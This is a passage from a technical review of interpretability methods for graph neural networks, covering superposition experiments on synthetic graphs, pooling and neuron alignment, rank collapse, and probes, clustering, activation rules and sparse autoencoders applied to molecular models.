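The first dataset, PAIRWISE, consists of chains of 20 nodes. Each node has one of 16 types with probability 0.9 and is otherwise blank. A chain belongs to class $t$ if two adjacent nodes both have type $t$, so it can belong to several classes or none. Each class applies to about 6% of chains. All chains have the same shape, so differences in structure can't affect the result.

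Pertl and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 2,000 chains and varied the width of the second layer. At the node level, they looked for the concepts "is type $t$" and "is next to type $t$". As the layer widened, overlap fell, rose near a width of 16, and then fell again. GCN, GIN and GAT all followed this pattern, though GAT usually had smaller peaks and GCN had smoother curves.

In their explanation, extra width gives existing concepts more room but also lets the network form new ones, and the second effect dominates for a while near a width of 16. The way they count concepts contributes to this. They include a node-level concept only if its probe has an AUC of at least 0.60, where AUC is the chance that a node with the concept gets a higher probe value than a node without it. If 10 concepts pass on 8 effective axes, the index is 1.25. If 16 pass on 10 axes in a wider layer, the index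 is 1.6, even if the first 10 haven't moved any closer together.

In wide layers, the graph-level directions were close to the ideal arrangement, but the node-level ones often overlapped as much as random directions. The training loss depends only on the class scores, so it doesn't directly reward the network for separating "is type 3" from "is type 7" at each node. Keeping all 32 node-level concepts at right angles would also take 32 neurons. In GIN, many types shared a general axis and differed only by small amounts, which the readout could still use.

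Some of the difference between the two levels may come from how Pertl and colleagues calculate overlap. For the class averages, they first remove an offset that all the classes share, since it would make every pair look similar. They leave any such offset in the node-level probes.

### Rings of three to six nodes

The second dataset, CONJUNCTION, contains only structural information. Each graph contains several separate rings of three to six nodes, joined by short paths, and each node's only input is its degree. Label A requires both a triangle and a six-ring, and label B requires both a four-ring and a five-ring. Pertl and colleagues trained three-layer networks with 16 neurons per layer, using 250 random seeds for each architecture. They then fitted probes for "in a ring of length $\ell$" at the node level and "the graph has a ring of length $\ell$" after pooling.

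Sixteen neurons are more than enough to represent four concepts separately, but the directions still overlapped. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one pair of ring directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9.

| Network | Node level, mean pooling | Node level, max pooling | Graph level, mean pooling | Graph level, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
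| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The pairs were usually triangles and four-rings, or five-rings and six-rings. In 15% of GCN runs with mean pooling, all four directions nearly coincided, which suggests that a single direction represented being in any ring.

Pertl and colleagues explain the similarity between rings of neighbouring lengths using closed walks, which end where they began. Each message-passing layer extends walks by one edge, so a network's output is roughly a weighted sum of walk counts of different lengths. Detectors for different rings have to reuse the same few counts, and rings of similar length need similar weights. Pertl and colleagues estimate that a network with $L$ layers can use closed walks of up to about $2L+1$ steps, which is seven steps for three layers.

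This account is plausible but untested, and ordinary message passing can't distinguish closed walks from open ones. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* supports the more general part of this account. It examines four standard GNNs and finds that some produce node vectors linked to walks of a specific length starting at the node, while others give all nodes the same vector.

The overlap between five-rings and six-rings may have a more direct cause in how the graphs are built. Each ring connects to the rest of the graph at only one node, the junction, and all its other nodes have degree 2. If the surroundings of the two junctions are the same, the junction and its two neighbors in the ring have the same pattern of degrees within three steps in a five-ring as in a six-ring. A three-layer network therefore can't distinguish these three of the five-ring's five nodes from their counterparts in a six-ring,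 and any probe must give each pair the same value.

The low AUC requirement makes the result harder to interpret. A graph with one ring of each length has 18 ring nodes and, on average, about 7.5 others. A neuron that responded equally to every ring node would detect "in a six-ring" with an AUC of about 0.69, well above the cut-off. Probes for all four lengths could therefore pass in a network that represents only whether a node is in a ring, and their directions would be nearly the same. The probes would then all be measuring the same concept, whereas superposition, as Shi and colleagues define it, requires the network to keep enough information to recover all four.

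Some of the networks must keep more than that, because they classified every test graph correctly. Many accurate networks had high overlap, but two directions with a cosine of 0.9 are still 26 degrees apart, and later steps can use the difference. The graph-level directions in GIN fit this explanation. With mean pooling, the triangle direction aligned with the six-ring direction, its partner in label A, while the four-ring and five-ring directions pointed in opposite ways. Pertl and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject graphs that have only one of the two rings a label requires.

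*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. Some share them only to save space, because they rarely occur together. Others share them because they are related, like the days of the week, whose vectors in language models can form a circle. The ring directions look more like the second kind, since the network had plenty of unused space and the closest directions belonged to rings of similar length. If so, widening the layer may not separate them.

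### Sharper pooling and single neurons

Even when concepts have perfectly separate directions, those directions may not line up with individual neurons. To measure this, Pertl and colleagues define an alignment index, which divides the largest coordinate of each concept's direction by the direction's length and averages the results. The index is 1 when every concept's direction lies along a single neuron's axis, even if several concepts share that neuron. A direction split equally between two neurons, (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71. The lowest possible value in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt{d}$, reached when all coordinates have the same size. Pertl and colleagues give this as the value for random directions, but random directions score higher on average. With 16 neurons, they average about 0.5 and the minimum is 0.25, so an index of 0.5 would show no more alignment than chance.

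They tested whether pooling affects alignment with a formula that ranges from the mean to the maximum. For activations that aren't negative, the pooled value of a neuron over $N$ nodes and its gradient are

$$h = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j^p\Big)^{\frac{1}{p}-1} x_i^{\,p-1}.$$

When $p = 1$, $h$ is the mean of the $N$ activations, and its gradient with respect to each one is $1/N$. As $p$ grows, $h$ approaches the maximum, and larger activations get larger gradients. The gradient controls how strongly training changes an activation, so a neuron that already responds strongly to a concept tends to end up representing more of it.

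This happens only if other nodes are active too. Suppose a graph has two nodes, and a concept at the first gives neuron A the value 2 and neuron B the value 0.5. With $p = 4$, the gradients for the first node are:

| Activation of the second node in both neurons | Gradient for A | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Both neurons get the same gradient when the second node is inactive, but A gets eight times as much as B when it is active. This agrees with the view of Pertl and colleagues that sharper pooling favours single neurons because of irrelevant activity, or noise.

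Under max pooling, noise also causes more information loss when a concept is spread over several neurons. Suppose one node has the concept and another node has noise of 0.8 in each of two neurons. If the concept is stored in the first neuron alone, as (1, 0), pooling gives (1, 0.8), which keeps the full signal in that neuron. If it is spread equally over both, as (0.71, 0.71), pooling gives (0.8, 0.8), which is just the noise. Pertl and colleagues simulated this in 2 to 20 dimensions and found that vectors aligned with one neuron lost less information than randomly oriented ones.

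In networks trained on PAIRWISE with 16 seeds per setting, alignment rose once $p$ exceeded 1, in layers of both 10 and 22 neurons. Sharper pooling over the whole graph mainly affected the graph-level directions. Using the same formula to combine neighbours in the last message-passing layer raised alignment at both the node and graph levels and reduced the number of node-level concepts per axis. In the 10-neuron layers, alignment sometimes fell again above $p = 2$, where training was less stable.

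CONJUNCTION gives weaker support. Max pooling should discourage a network from storing triangles and six-rings on one neuron, because the maximum is the same whether the graph has one of them or both. Pertl and colleagues conclude that it reduces node-level overlap in all three architectures. But with 250 runs, the drops of 3 points for GIN and 1 point for GAT could be chance. GIN's graph-level overlap rose from 1.1% to 9.2%, too large a change to dismiss. Only GCN showed a clear drop in overlap at both levels.

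The networks that Xuanyuan and colleagues studied pooled by sum, which, like the mean, gives every node the same gradient. Any alignment they found must therefore have another source, such as the ReLUs, which act on each neuron separately. MUTAG networks trained for 400 epochs had the same test accuracy as those trained for 100, but their neurons had lower match scores. This could be because concepts spread over shared directions, or because neurons learned properties missing from the concept list.

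### Rank collapse

Some networks use fewer dimensions than their width allows. Pertl and colleagues count the dimensions in use by putting the pooled vectors of all graphs in a matrix and counting the singular values that are at least one ten-thousandth of the largest. They call a network collapsed if this count is smaller than the number of concepts it has learned. The concepts then have to share axes, however wide the layer is. On PAIRWISE, some runs used all 16 dimensions, while others used far fewer.

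One cause is dead channels. If a neuron's value before the final ReLU is negative at every node of every graph, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere and the layer loses a dimension. The gradient through that ReLU is also zero, so the neuron is hard to revive. A leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of negative values, avoids the problem. In 15 runs of a small GIN, it left far fewer dead channels than the standard ReLU.

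The second cause involves the loss, which rewards low scores for classes that don't apply, so the directions of different classes tend to form obtuse angles. Suppose three classes lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each scores −0.5 on the others' graphs. If one of them turns partly into an unused third dimension, with a component of 0.6 along it, its scores on the others' graphs rise to −0.4, and the loss from each of those scores rises from 0.47 to 0.51. A small turn into a new dimension therefore increases the loss slightly, even if a larger one would eventually reduce it. During training, Pertl and colleagues saw small singular values rise briefly and then fall back.

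They report more collapse in narrower layers, in GIN than in GCN, and with more classes. The difference between GIN and GCN fits the first cause, because GIN applies ReLUs after gathering the neighbours' vectors, while their GCN has none after its last gathering step. The other two trends follow partly from the definition, since a layer with fewer neurons than concepts always counts as collapsed. The argument about angles would imply the opposite trends, because a narrow layer can't fit many directions that are all at obtuse angles to one another.

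Deep GNNs lose dimensions for a different reason. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) shows that repeated message passing can push the matrix of node vectors towards rank one, where every neuron is a multiple of the same pattern and so carries the same mixture of concepts. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) cites recent work finding that rank reveals this decline more reliably than the usual measure of smoothing, which can miss it at around ten layers. This loss of rank could help explain the low match scores of the ten-layer networks in the previous section, but the collapse on PAIRWISE happened in networks with only two layers.

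### Design advice and its limits

To make GNNs more interpretable, Pertl and colleagues recommend slightly wider layers, a leaky ReLU in the final MLP, and pooling that is sharper than the mean but still stable to train. To separate concepts at the node level, they suggest also using the sharper formula to aggregate neighbours in the last layer. They say these changes needn't reduce accuracy.

That may not hold for tasks that depend on counting. The handmade neuron described earlier is active at the nitrogen of each nitro group. Its mean is 50% higher for dinitrobenzene than for nitrobenzene, while its maximum is the same for both. With $p = 4$, the pooled value is only 11% higher. A chemist who needs to distinguish one nitro group from two would get clearer neurons but a weaker signal. Neither PAIRWISE nor CONJUNCTION tests this, because their labels depend only on whether a pattern is present.

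The experiments used small networks and synthetic graphs, with concepts chosen in advance. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues list the work as the only study of superposition in message-passing networks and note that it includes no interventions. Changing the activations along a concept's direction would show whether the network uses that direction. They also cite a researcher who concluded that a time-series forecasting network didn't need superposition, so findings from one kind of network may not carry over to another.

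*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) examines GraphCast, a weather model that includes a much larger GNN. It looks for combinations of neurons from the start, because earlier studies of other networks found that many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Nobody seems to have repeated the overlap measurements on MUTAG or another molecular dataset, where researchers could check whether networks with more overlap also have neurons with lower match scores.

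## How are concepts found when they are spread over many neurons?

A weighted sum of neurons can detect a concept that no single neuron matches. In the rotated layer of the previous section, nitro atoms have the vector (0.71, 0.71) and ring atoms have (−0.71, 0.71), so adding the two neurons gives 1.4 for nitro atoms and 0 for ring atoms. Researchers look for such combinations with linear probes, clustering, activation rules and sparse autoencoders. A probe starts from a concept the researcher has chosen, while the other methods look for patterns in the activations that someone has to name afterwards.

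### Linear probes

To fit a linear probe, researchers freeze the trained network, take a vector $x$ from one of its layers for every graph or node, and compute the property $z$ that interests them. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\hat z = w \cdot x + b$ comes as close as possible to $z$. The weights give the property's direction in that layer. For numerical properties, the usual score is

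$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the probe}}{\text{variance of } z}.$$

A score of 1 means the probe is always right, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average every time.

*Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) applied probes to GNNs to test for properties such as how many hydrogen atoms a molecule has or whether it contains an aromatic ring. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues extended the approach to properties from graph theory, such as the number of squares (four-node cycles) and the average distance between nodes.

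Their main test, Grid-House, uses the artificial graphs mentioned earlier: 2,000 random trees, each joined to a grid, a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or both. The network has to distinguish graphs that contain both (the positive class, with 5 squares) from the rest (the negative class, with 4 or 1). Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues trained each network 20 times and probed the most accurate version. The table gives $R^2$ for the pooled vector, then for each later layer.

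| Network | Test accuracy | Squares | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90% | 0.77, 0.77, 0.74, 0.72 | 0.31, 0.39, 0.06, 0.03 |
| GCN with a penalty on large weights | 97% | 0.86, 0.86, 0.83, 0.81 | 0.68, 0.80, 0.23, 0.09 |
| GAT | 97% | 0.87, 0.64, 0.63 | 0.89, 0.17, 0.17 |
| GIN | 100% | 0.87, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.22, 0.89, 0.11 |

The class alone accounts for much of the high scores for squares. Suppose that the classes are balanced and that houses and grids are equally common in the negative class. The number of squares then has a mean of 3.75 and a variance of 2.69. A probe given only the class would predict 5 for positive graphs and 2.5 for negative ones. Its average squared error would be 1.125, for an $R^2$ of 1 − 1.125/2.69 = 0.58. The GAT's last two layers score 0.64 and 0.63, so these layers may contain little more than the class.

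The best GIN score, 0.93, is well above 0.58. The same layer scores 0.89 for triangles, where the class alone would give 0.33. This layer must therefore separate grids from houses within the negative class, which the task doesn't require. These scores don't show that the layer counts squares, however. If a layer separates three types of graph, and the three groups don't lie on one line, a linear probe can recover any number that depends only on the type, even one chosen arbitrarily.

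Subtracting the number of nodes from the number of edges is enough to solve the task, although Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues describe counting squares as necessary. If a single edge joins each motif to the tree, the difference is 1 for a graph with a house, 3 for one with a grid and 5 for one with both. A probe given only this difference would predict the number of squares with an $R^2$ of 0.93, the same as the highest score in the table.

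The GIN pools by mean, so it can compute the average degree more easily than this difference. With the graph sizes that Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues give (12 to 30 nodes in total), a single cut-off on average degree would classify about 94% of the graphs correctly, more than the plain GCN did. The GIN made no mistakes, so it must use something more precise than this cut-off, but the probe scores don't show what.

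Across the networks studied, accuracy and the highest probe score have a correlation of 0.992, which is unsurprising if the probes partly measure how well a layer separates the classes.

### Probing a toxicity network

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also probed networks trained on ClinTox, a set of 1,491 drug compounds labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The GIN was 93% accurate, the GAT 92% and the GCN 91%. Only about one compound in thirteen is labelled toxic, so these accuracies are close to the roughly 92% that a network would score by always answering "non-toxic".

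The GIN has five message-passing layers, a pooling step and three further layers. A dash means that the fitting procedure did not converge.

| Property | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Pooled | Next layer | Next layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of atoms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Average path length | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
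| Average degree | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Spectral radius | 0.70 | 0.61 | – | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix and tends to be higher for graphs with well-connected hubs. Algebraic connectivity measures how hard it is to cut a graph into two parts.

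The probe's perfect scores for the number of atoms come from how its input is built. Before pooling, a molecule has one vector per atom, but a linear probe needs an input of fixed size. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues therefore sort the atom vectors by length, join them end to end and fill the remaining places with zeros. The probe can predict the number of atoms from the position of these zeros, even if no neuron encodes it. This probably makes average path length easier to predict too, since larger molecules tend to have longer paths.

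After pooling, average degree has the highest score. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues connect it with valency, the number of bonds an atom forms, and argue that atoms with high valency make molecules less stable and less compatible with living things. Their example is sulphur with a valency of six. But a connected molecule with $N$ atoms and $r$ independent rings has $N - 1 + r$ bonds in its graph, so its average degree is

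$$\frac{2(N-1+r)}{N} = 2 + \frac{2(r-1)}{N}.$$

This depends only on the number of atoms and rings, so replacing an oxygen with a sulphur or turning a single bond into a double one doesn't change it. In any case, many ordinary medicines, including the sulphonamide antibiotics, contain sulphur with a valency of six.

The high score has a simpler explanation. Probes on single atoms recovered degree with an $R^2$ of at least 0.85 in every layer. If the network pools by mean, averaging the atoms' vectors gives a vector that contains the average degree, whatever the network has learned about toxicity. At the output layer, where the network makes its prediction, $R^2$ is only 0.07 for spectral radius and even lower for algebraic connectivity. The ClinTox results therefore show that these properties are easy to read from the middle of the network, but give little reason to think that they drive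 its predictions.

### Clusters of activations

Probes can find only the concepts that the researcher chooses to test for. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) instead groups nodes whose vectors are similar and treats each group as a concept. It applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to the vectors from the last message-passing layer. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ points as centres. It assigns every node to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its nodes' vectors, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. A person then looks at some nodes from each cluster, together with their surroundings, and decides what they have in common.

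Clustering uses the distances between whole vectors, so it doesn't matter whether a concept lines up with a neuron. Rotating the layer's vectors leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters stay the same.

The drawback is that each node belongs to exactly one cluster, although it may have several concepts. In nitrobenzene, C1 is in a ring and also next to a nitrogen. If the ring carbons form one cluster and the atoms next to a nitrogen form another, C1 can be in only one of them. A third cluster for atoms with both properties would solve this case, but covering every combination of ten independent yes-or-no properties would take 1,024 clusters.

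For graph classification, one can combine the concepts of a graph's nodes or cluster the pooled vectors of whole graphs. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2023), in *GCI*, clustered whole graphs and replaced the visual inspection with a score. An expert writes each proposed description as a small program $h$ that returns true or false for a graph. The alignment of the description with a cluster $G$ is the share of its graphs for which the program returns true:

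$$q(G,h) = \frac{|\{g \in G : h(g)\text{ is true}\}|}{|G|}.$$

Alignment measures only precision, so a description that fits nearly every graph in the dataset gets a high score for every cluster. "Contains carbon" would have an alignment close to 1 with any cluster of drug molecules. It is useful to compare a description's score on the real clusters with its score on clusters whose members have been shuffled. Kazhdan and colleagues did this for artificial graphs with coloured nodes, and the real clusters scored clearly higher. They did not make the comparison for molecules.

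Their molecular experiment used BBBP, a dataset on whether compounds can pass from the blood into the brain. They trained a four-layer GCN, which reached an AUROC (the AUC defined earlier) of 0.88, and sorted the molecules of each class into ten clusters. They wrote programs for seven structures: hydroxyl, ketone, phenyl, chlorine, fluorine and carboxyl groups, and any aromatic ring. Hydroxyl, ketone and aromatic rings had high alignment with some clusters in both classes. One cluster contained only a single unusual molecule, so its alignment scores are not evidence of a shared concept.

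Kazhdan and colleagues then measured how complete the seven descriptions were. They trained a classifier to predict whether a molecule enters the brain from the seven true-or-false values alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.76. Chance is 0.5, so the classifier achieved about two thirds of the GCN's improvement over chance. However, its inputs come directly from the molecules, not from the clusters or the GCN's activations. The score therefore measures how useful functional groups are for the task, and it would be the same if the GCN had learned nothing about them.

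A cluster can reflect a property of the input that the network doesn't need. In a separate experiment, Kazhdan and colleagues trained a GCN to tell red graphs from blue ones, after adding a purple node to 15% of the graphs in each class and a square to another random 15%. Neither addition helps with the task, yet the clusters matched both with a precision above 70%.

### Activation rules

Combinations of active neurons also carry information. In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) search for sets of neurons that are active together at some node in many graphs of one predicted class. Their method, INSIDE-GNN, first converts each activation in a layer to one if it is above zero and to zero otherwise. A rule consists of a set of neurons $A$ and a class $c$. A graph supports the rule if the network assigns it to class $c$ and at least one of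 its nodes activates every neuron in $A$.

Far too many sets meet this definition for anyone to read them all, so the method ranks them by how surprising they are. It starts with a background model, which gives the probability $P(v,k)$ that neuron $k$ is active at node $v$. The model reflects only how many neurons each node activates and how many nodes activate each neuron. The information in a rule is

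$$\text{IC} = \sum_{G\,\in\,\text{support}} \max_{v}\ \sum_{k \in A} -\log_2 P(v,k)$$

where the maximum is over the nodes of $G$ that activate the rule. Dividing by $1 + 0.6|A|$ penalises long rules, which are harder to understand.

For example, suppose neuron 1 has an activation probability of 1/2 at every node and neuron 2 has an activation probability of 1/4. A node that activates both contributes 1 + 2 = 3 bits, or 1.36 per graph after dividing by 2.2. Neuron 2 on its own contributes 2 bits, or 1.25 after dividing by 1.6. The pair therefore ranks higher if it occurs in at least 92% as many graphs as neuron 2 does.

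To find rules specific to a class, the method subtracts the same neurons' score in the other class, with weights that allow for unequal class sizes. After selecting the best rule, it sets the probability of each activation the rule covers to 1. Those activations are no longer surprising, so another rule gains nothing by covering them. The method then searches again with the updated probabilities. The search skips only branches that provably can't contain a better rule, and took between three minutes and two and a half days per dataset.

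Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained a GCN with three layers of 20 neurons on each of six datasets and extracted up to ten rules per layer and class. They then counted how many nodes in each graph activated each rule, and trained a decision tree to predict the GCN's output from those counts. The last two columns of the table come from a different test, described below.

| Dataset | Graphs | GCN test accuracy | Rules | Tree agrees with GCN | Prediction changes: rules | Prediction changes: best rival |
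|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 (house or five-ring) | 1,000 | 97% | 20 | 98% | 92% | 52% |
| Aids (activity against HIV) | 2,000 | 99% | 60 | 96% | 6% | 2% |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 1,640 | 79% | 60 | 89% | 26% | 13% |
| Mutagen (mutagenicity) | 4,337 | 79% | 60 | 87% | 63% | 31% |
| DD (proteins) | 1,168 | 69% | 47 | 86% | 42% | 9% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 77% | 29 | 87% | 9% | 8% |

The trees' predictions match the networks' fairly closely, although some of this agreement is easy to achieve on datasets where one class dominates, such as Aids and BBBP. A person can't learn much from the trees, because each input is still a set of numbered neurons.

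To translate a rule into a structure, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compare the surroundings of the nodes that activate it with the surroundings of other nodes. They look for a property or subgraph $P$ with a high weighted relative accuracy:

$$\text{WRAcc}(P) = (\text{share of cases with } P) \times (\text{share of those that activate the rule} - \text{overall share}).$$

The highest possible score is 0.25, reached when half of the cases activate the rule and the property picks out exactly those cases. On BA2, one rule combines six of the 20 neurons in the last layer and occurs in 474 house graphs but only 16 five-ring graphs. The nodes that activate it have two neighbours, belong to no triangle and have one neighbour that does, a description that scores 0.24. In a house, these nodes are the two bottom corners.

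Message passing can't detect triangles in general, so the six neurons must respond to something that correlates with triangles in this dataset, probably the degrees of nearby nodes. Like the formulas for single neurons, the translated rules describe where the neurons are active but not how the network computes their activations.

On the Mutagen dataset, the subgraphs include a nitrogen with two oxygens, a nitrogen with two hydrogens and a chain of six carbons. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues identify them as parts of known toxicophores: aromatic nitro groups, aromatic amines and certain regions of fused rings. Several rules lead to the same subgraph, much as several neurons in the MUTAG network detected nitro groups.

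The last two columns of the table show how often the GCN changes its prediction when the five edges that a method ranks as most important are removed. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call this measure fidelity, a term more often used for how well an explanation reproduces a network's answers. The table compares INSIDE-GNN's rules with GNNExplainer, the similar method PGExplainer and a gradient method. The rules do much better on most datasets, but the comparison favours them because INSIDE-GNN tries the deletions given by its different rules for each graph and keeps the most effective one, while each of the other methods gives only one. If every deletion had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, at least one of 20 would change it 64% of the time.

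The opposite test keeps only the nodes that activate the chosen rule and deletes the rest of the graph. On Mutagen, this changed 29% of predictions, compared with 14% for GNNExplainer, though GNNExplainer kept more of each graph. It changed 81% of predictions on Aids and 5% on DD, so how well a single rule accounts for the predictions depends heavily on the dataset.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the activation vectors of the first from a small number of ingredients. Those ingredients come from a dictionary, a list of directions usually several times longer than the number of neurons. For an activation vector $x$, a common version computes

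$$h = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b$$

and adjusts its weights to minimise the squared error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each entry of $h$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Older versions don't fix $k$ but add a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

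The method suits concepts in superposition. In the previous section, two neurons stored carbon, nitrogen and oxygen as three directions 120 degrees apart. A dictionary of three directions with $k = 1$ rebuilds every vector exactly and has one feature per element, whereas no rotation of the two neurons gives each element its own axis. The autoencoder doesn't need atom labels to learn this dictionary.

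The most detailed evidence on functional groups comes from transformers that process molecules as text, not from GNNs. Their input is SMILES, a notation in which nitromethane is written C[N+](=O)[O-]. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) studied SMI-TED, which represents a whole molecule as a vector of 768 numbers. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features, at most 80 of them active at a time, on vectors from five million molecules. The reconstructed vectors kept about 97% of the variance.

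For each of 14 functional groups, Cohen and colleagues then looked for the single feature and the single neuron that best predicted whether a molecule contains the group. They scored predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best feature scored higher than the best neuron for all 14 groups, eight of which appear in the table below. The last column gives the calculated F1 for answering "yes" for every molecule.

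| Group | Share of molecules | Best feature | Best neuron | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Chloride on carbon | 21.3% | 0.802 | 0.533 | 0.351 |
| Primary amine | 8.6% | 0.697 | 0.431 | 0.159 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Acetylenic carbon | 0.8% | 0.933 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
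| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

The difference is largest for rare groups, and nitrate is the extreme case. But a neuron can still be useful when its F1 for a rare group is low. A neuron that flagged 90% of the nitrates and only 3% of the other molecules would have an F1 of about 0.06, because nitrates are so rare that the false alarms would outnumber them by more than thirty to one.

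Two choices in the experiment also favour the features. There are eight times as many features as neurons, so the best feature is picked from more candidates. Cohen and colleagues also report the highest F1 from five test folds rather than the average. For rare groups, a fold may contain so few positive molecules that a perfect score is partly luck. Some of the other scores, such as 0.667 and 0.571, match simple fractions (2/3 and 4/7) that small counts produce.

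A fairer comparison uses all the neurons together. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, fitted one probe to all the features and another to all the neurons of a text-based transformer. The features scored higher on seven of the ten most common functional groups, by at most 0.04 in F1. Cohen and colleagues found that all the neurons together predicted toxicity to mitochondria as well as all the features did, but 213 neurons made a statistically significant contribution, compared with only 19 features. The autoencoder's main benefit is therefore to concentrate information in fewer numbers, rather than to recover information that a probe would miss.

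Researchers can also manipulate features. Cohen and colleagues set a feature linked to carbonyl groups to zero and converted the altered vector back to text. The resulting molecule had a chain of five carbons in place of the carbonyl group. This procedure produced valid molecules that differed from the originals for 749 of the 2,501 features they tried. Changing single neurons never produced such molecules, but they set the neurons to their average value instead of zero, which may be a smaller change.

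SMI-TED's vectors describe whole molecules, whereas a GNN has a vector for each atom. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the GNN case because it analyses the vectors of individual symbols in the text. Its model, MolFormer, is also a transformer. One of the features that best predicted mutagenicity was active on the charged nitrogen of nitro groups, and another was active on the nitrogens of azides.

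Many MolFormer features describe smaller pieces of molecules than chemists would name. Kenneth and colleagues found features for the bonds in amides and carboxylic acids rather than a separate feature for each group. A carbon–oxygen double bond activates the same feature in both groups, and a second feature, for the nitrogen in amides or the other oxygen in carboxylic acids, distinguishes the two. If a GNN did the same, a search for a single amide feature would fail even though the network could recognise amides.

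The text-based model also had features that track a symbol's position in the SMILES string. The same molecule can be written starting from different atoms, and rewriting it this way disturbed these features, especially in the early layers. An ordinary GNN's node vectors don't depend on the order in which the atoms are listed, which is one reason results from text-based models may not carry over to GNNs.

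At least one dictionary has been learned from inside a large GNN. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* applies a sparse autoencoder to the node vectors of GraphCast and finds features that correspond to weather phenomena. These features are not structural concepts, and could hardly be, because GraphCast uses the same graph of the globe for every forecast, so a node's degree stays the same while its weather changes.

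*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* also used a sparse autoencoder to extract its 128 factors from the molecule generator SynFlowNet. Nobody seems to have published a comparable set of features for the atom vectors of a GNN trained to predict molecular properties, so we don't yet know whether such features would match functional groups better than single neurons do.

### What each method assumes and needs

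| Method | What the researcher supplies | Main assumption | Work left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a list of properties, with the correct value for every graph or node | a weighted sum of neurons gives the property | checking that the probe isn't measuring something correlated with the property |
| Clustering | the number of clusters | nodes that share a concept have similar vectors | naming each cluster |
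| Activation rules | predictions in two classes, and the cost of each extra neuron | a concept corresponds to neurons that are active together | translating each rule into a subgraph or property |
| Sparse autoencoder | the size of the dictionary, the number of active features and many activation vectors | each vector is a sum of a few directions | naming hundreds or thousands of features |

The size of the dataset limits which method can be used. A probe for one property can work with a few hundred molecules, but a sparse autoencoder needs far more. An eightfold dictionary for a 64-neuron layer has 512 features, while MUTAG has only about 3,400 atoms, or fewer than seven per feature. Many of those atoms have identical surroundings and so identical vectors. Larger collections such as PubChem would provide enough molecules, though the network may behave differently on compounds unlike those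 it was trained on.

Activation rules are the only one of the four methods that depends on the individual neurons. After the rotation at the start of this section, a ring atom has a negative value in the first neuron, which counts as inactive, and a positive value in the second. A nitro atom activates both. A rule can identify nitro atoms by requiring both neurons to be active, but it can't identify ring atoms because it can't require a neuron to be inactive. A probe or a cluster could identify either kind of atom.

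For a known concept such as the nitro group, a probe is the most direct test. For discovering concepts that nobody has listed, clustering is the least demanding method to start with, and a probe can then check whether a named cluster corresponds to a direction. All of these methods work from the network's own vectors, so none can overcome the limits of message passing.

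## Does a good match show that the network has learned the concept?

A good match does not by itself show that the network has learned the concept. Another property with nearly the same mask may describe the neuron just as well, and an untrained network may contain an equally good match.

### Rival concepts with nearly the same mask

Suppose a neuron in a network for IMDB-Binary computes $\text{ReLU}(9-d)$, where $d$ is an actor's degree. The neuron is active up to degree 8, so the formula "degree at most 8" scores 1. Suppose also that, of 100 graphs in which the neuron is active, 90 have no actor of degree 8. On those 90 graphs, "degree at most 7" has the same mask and also scores 1.

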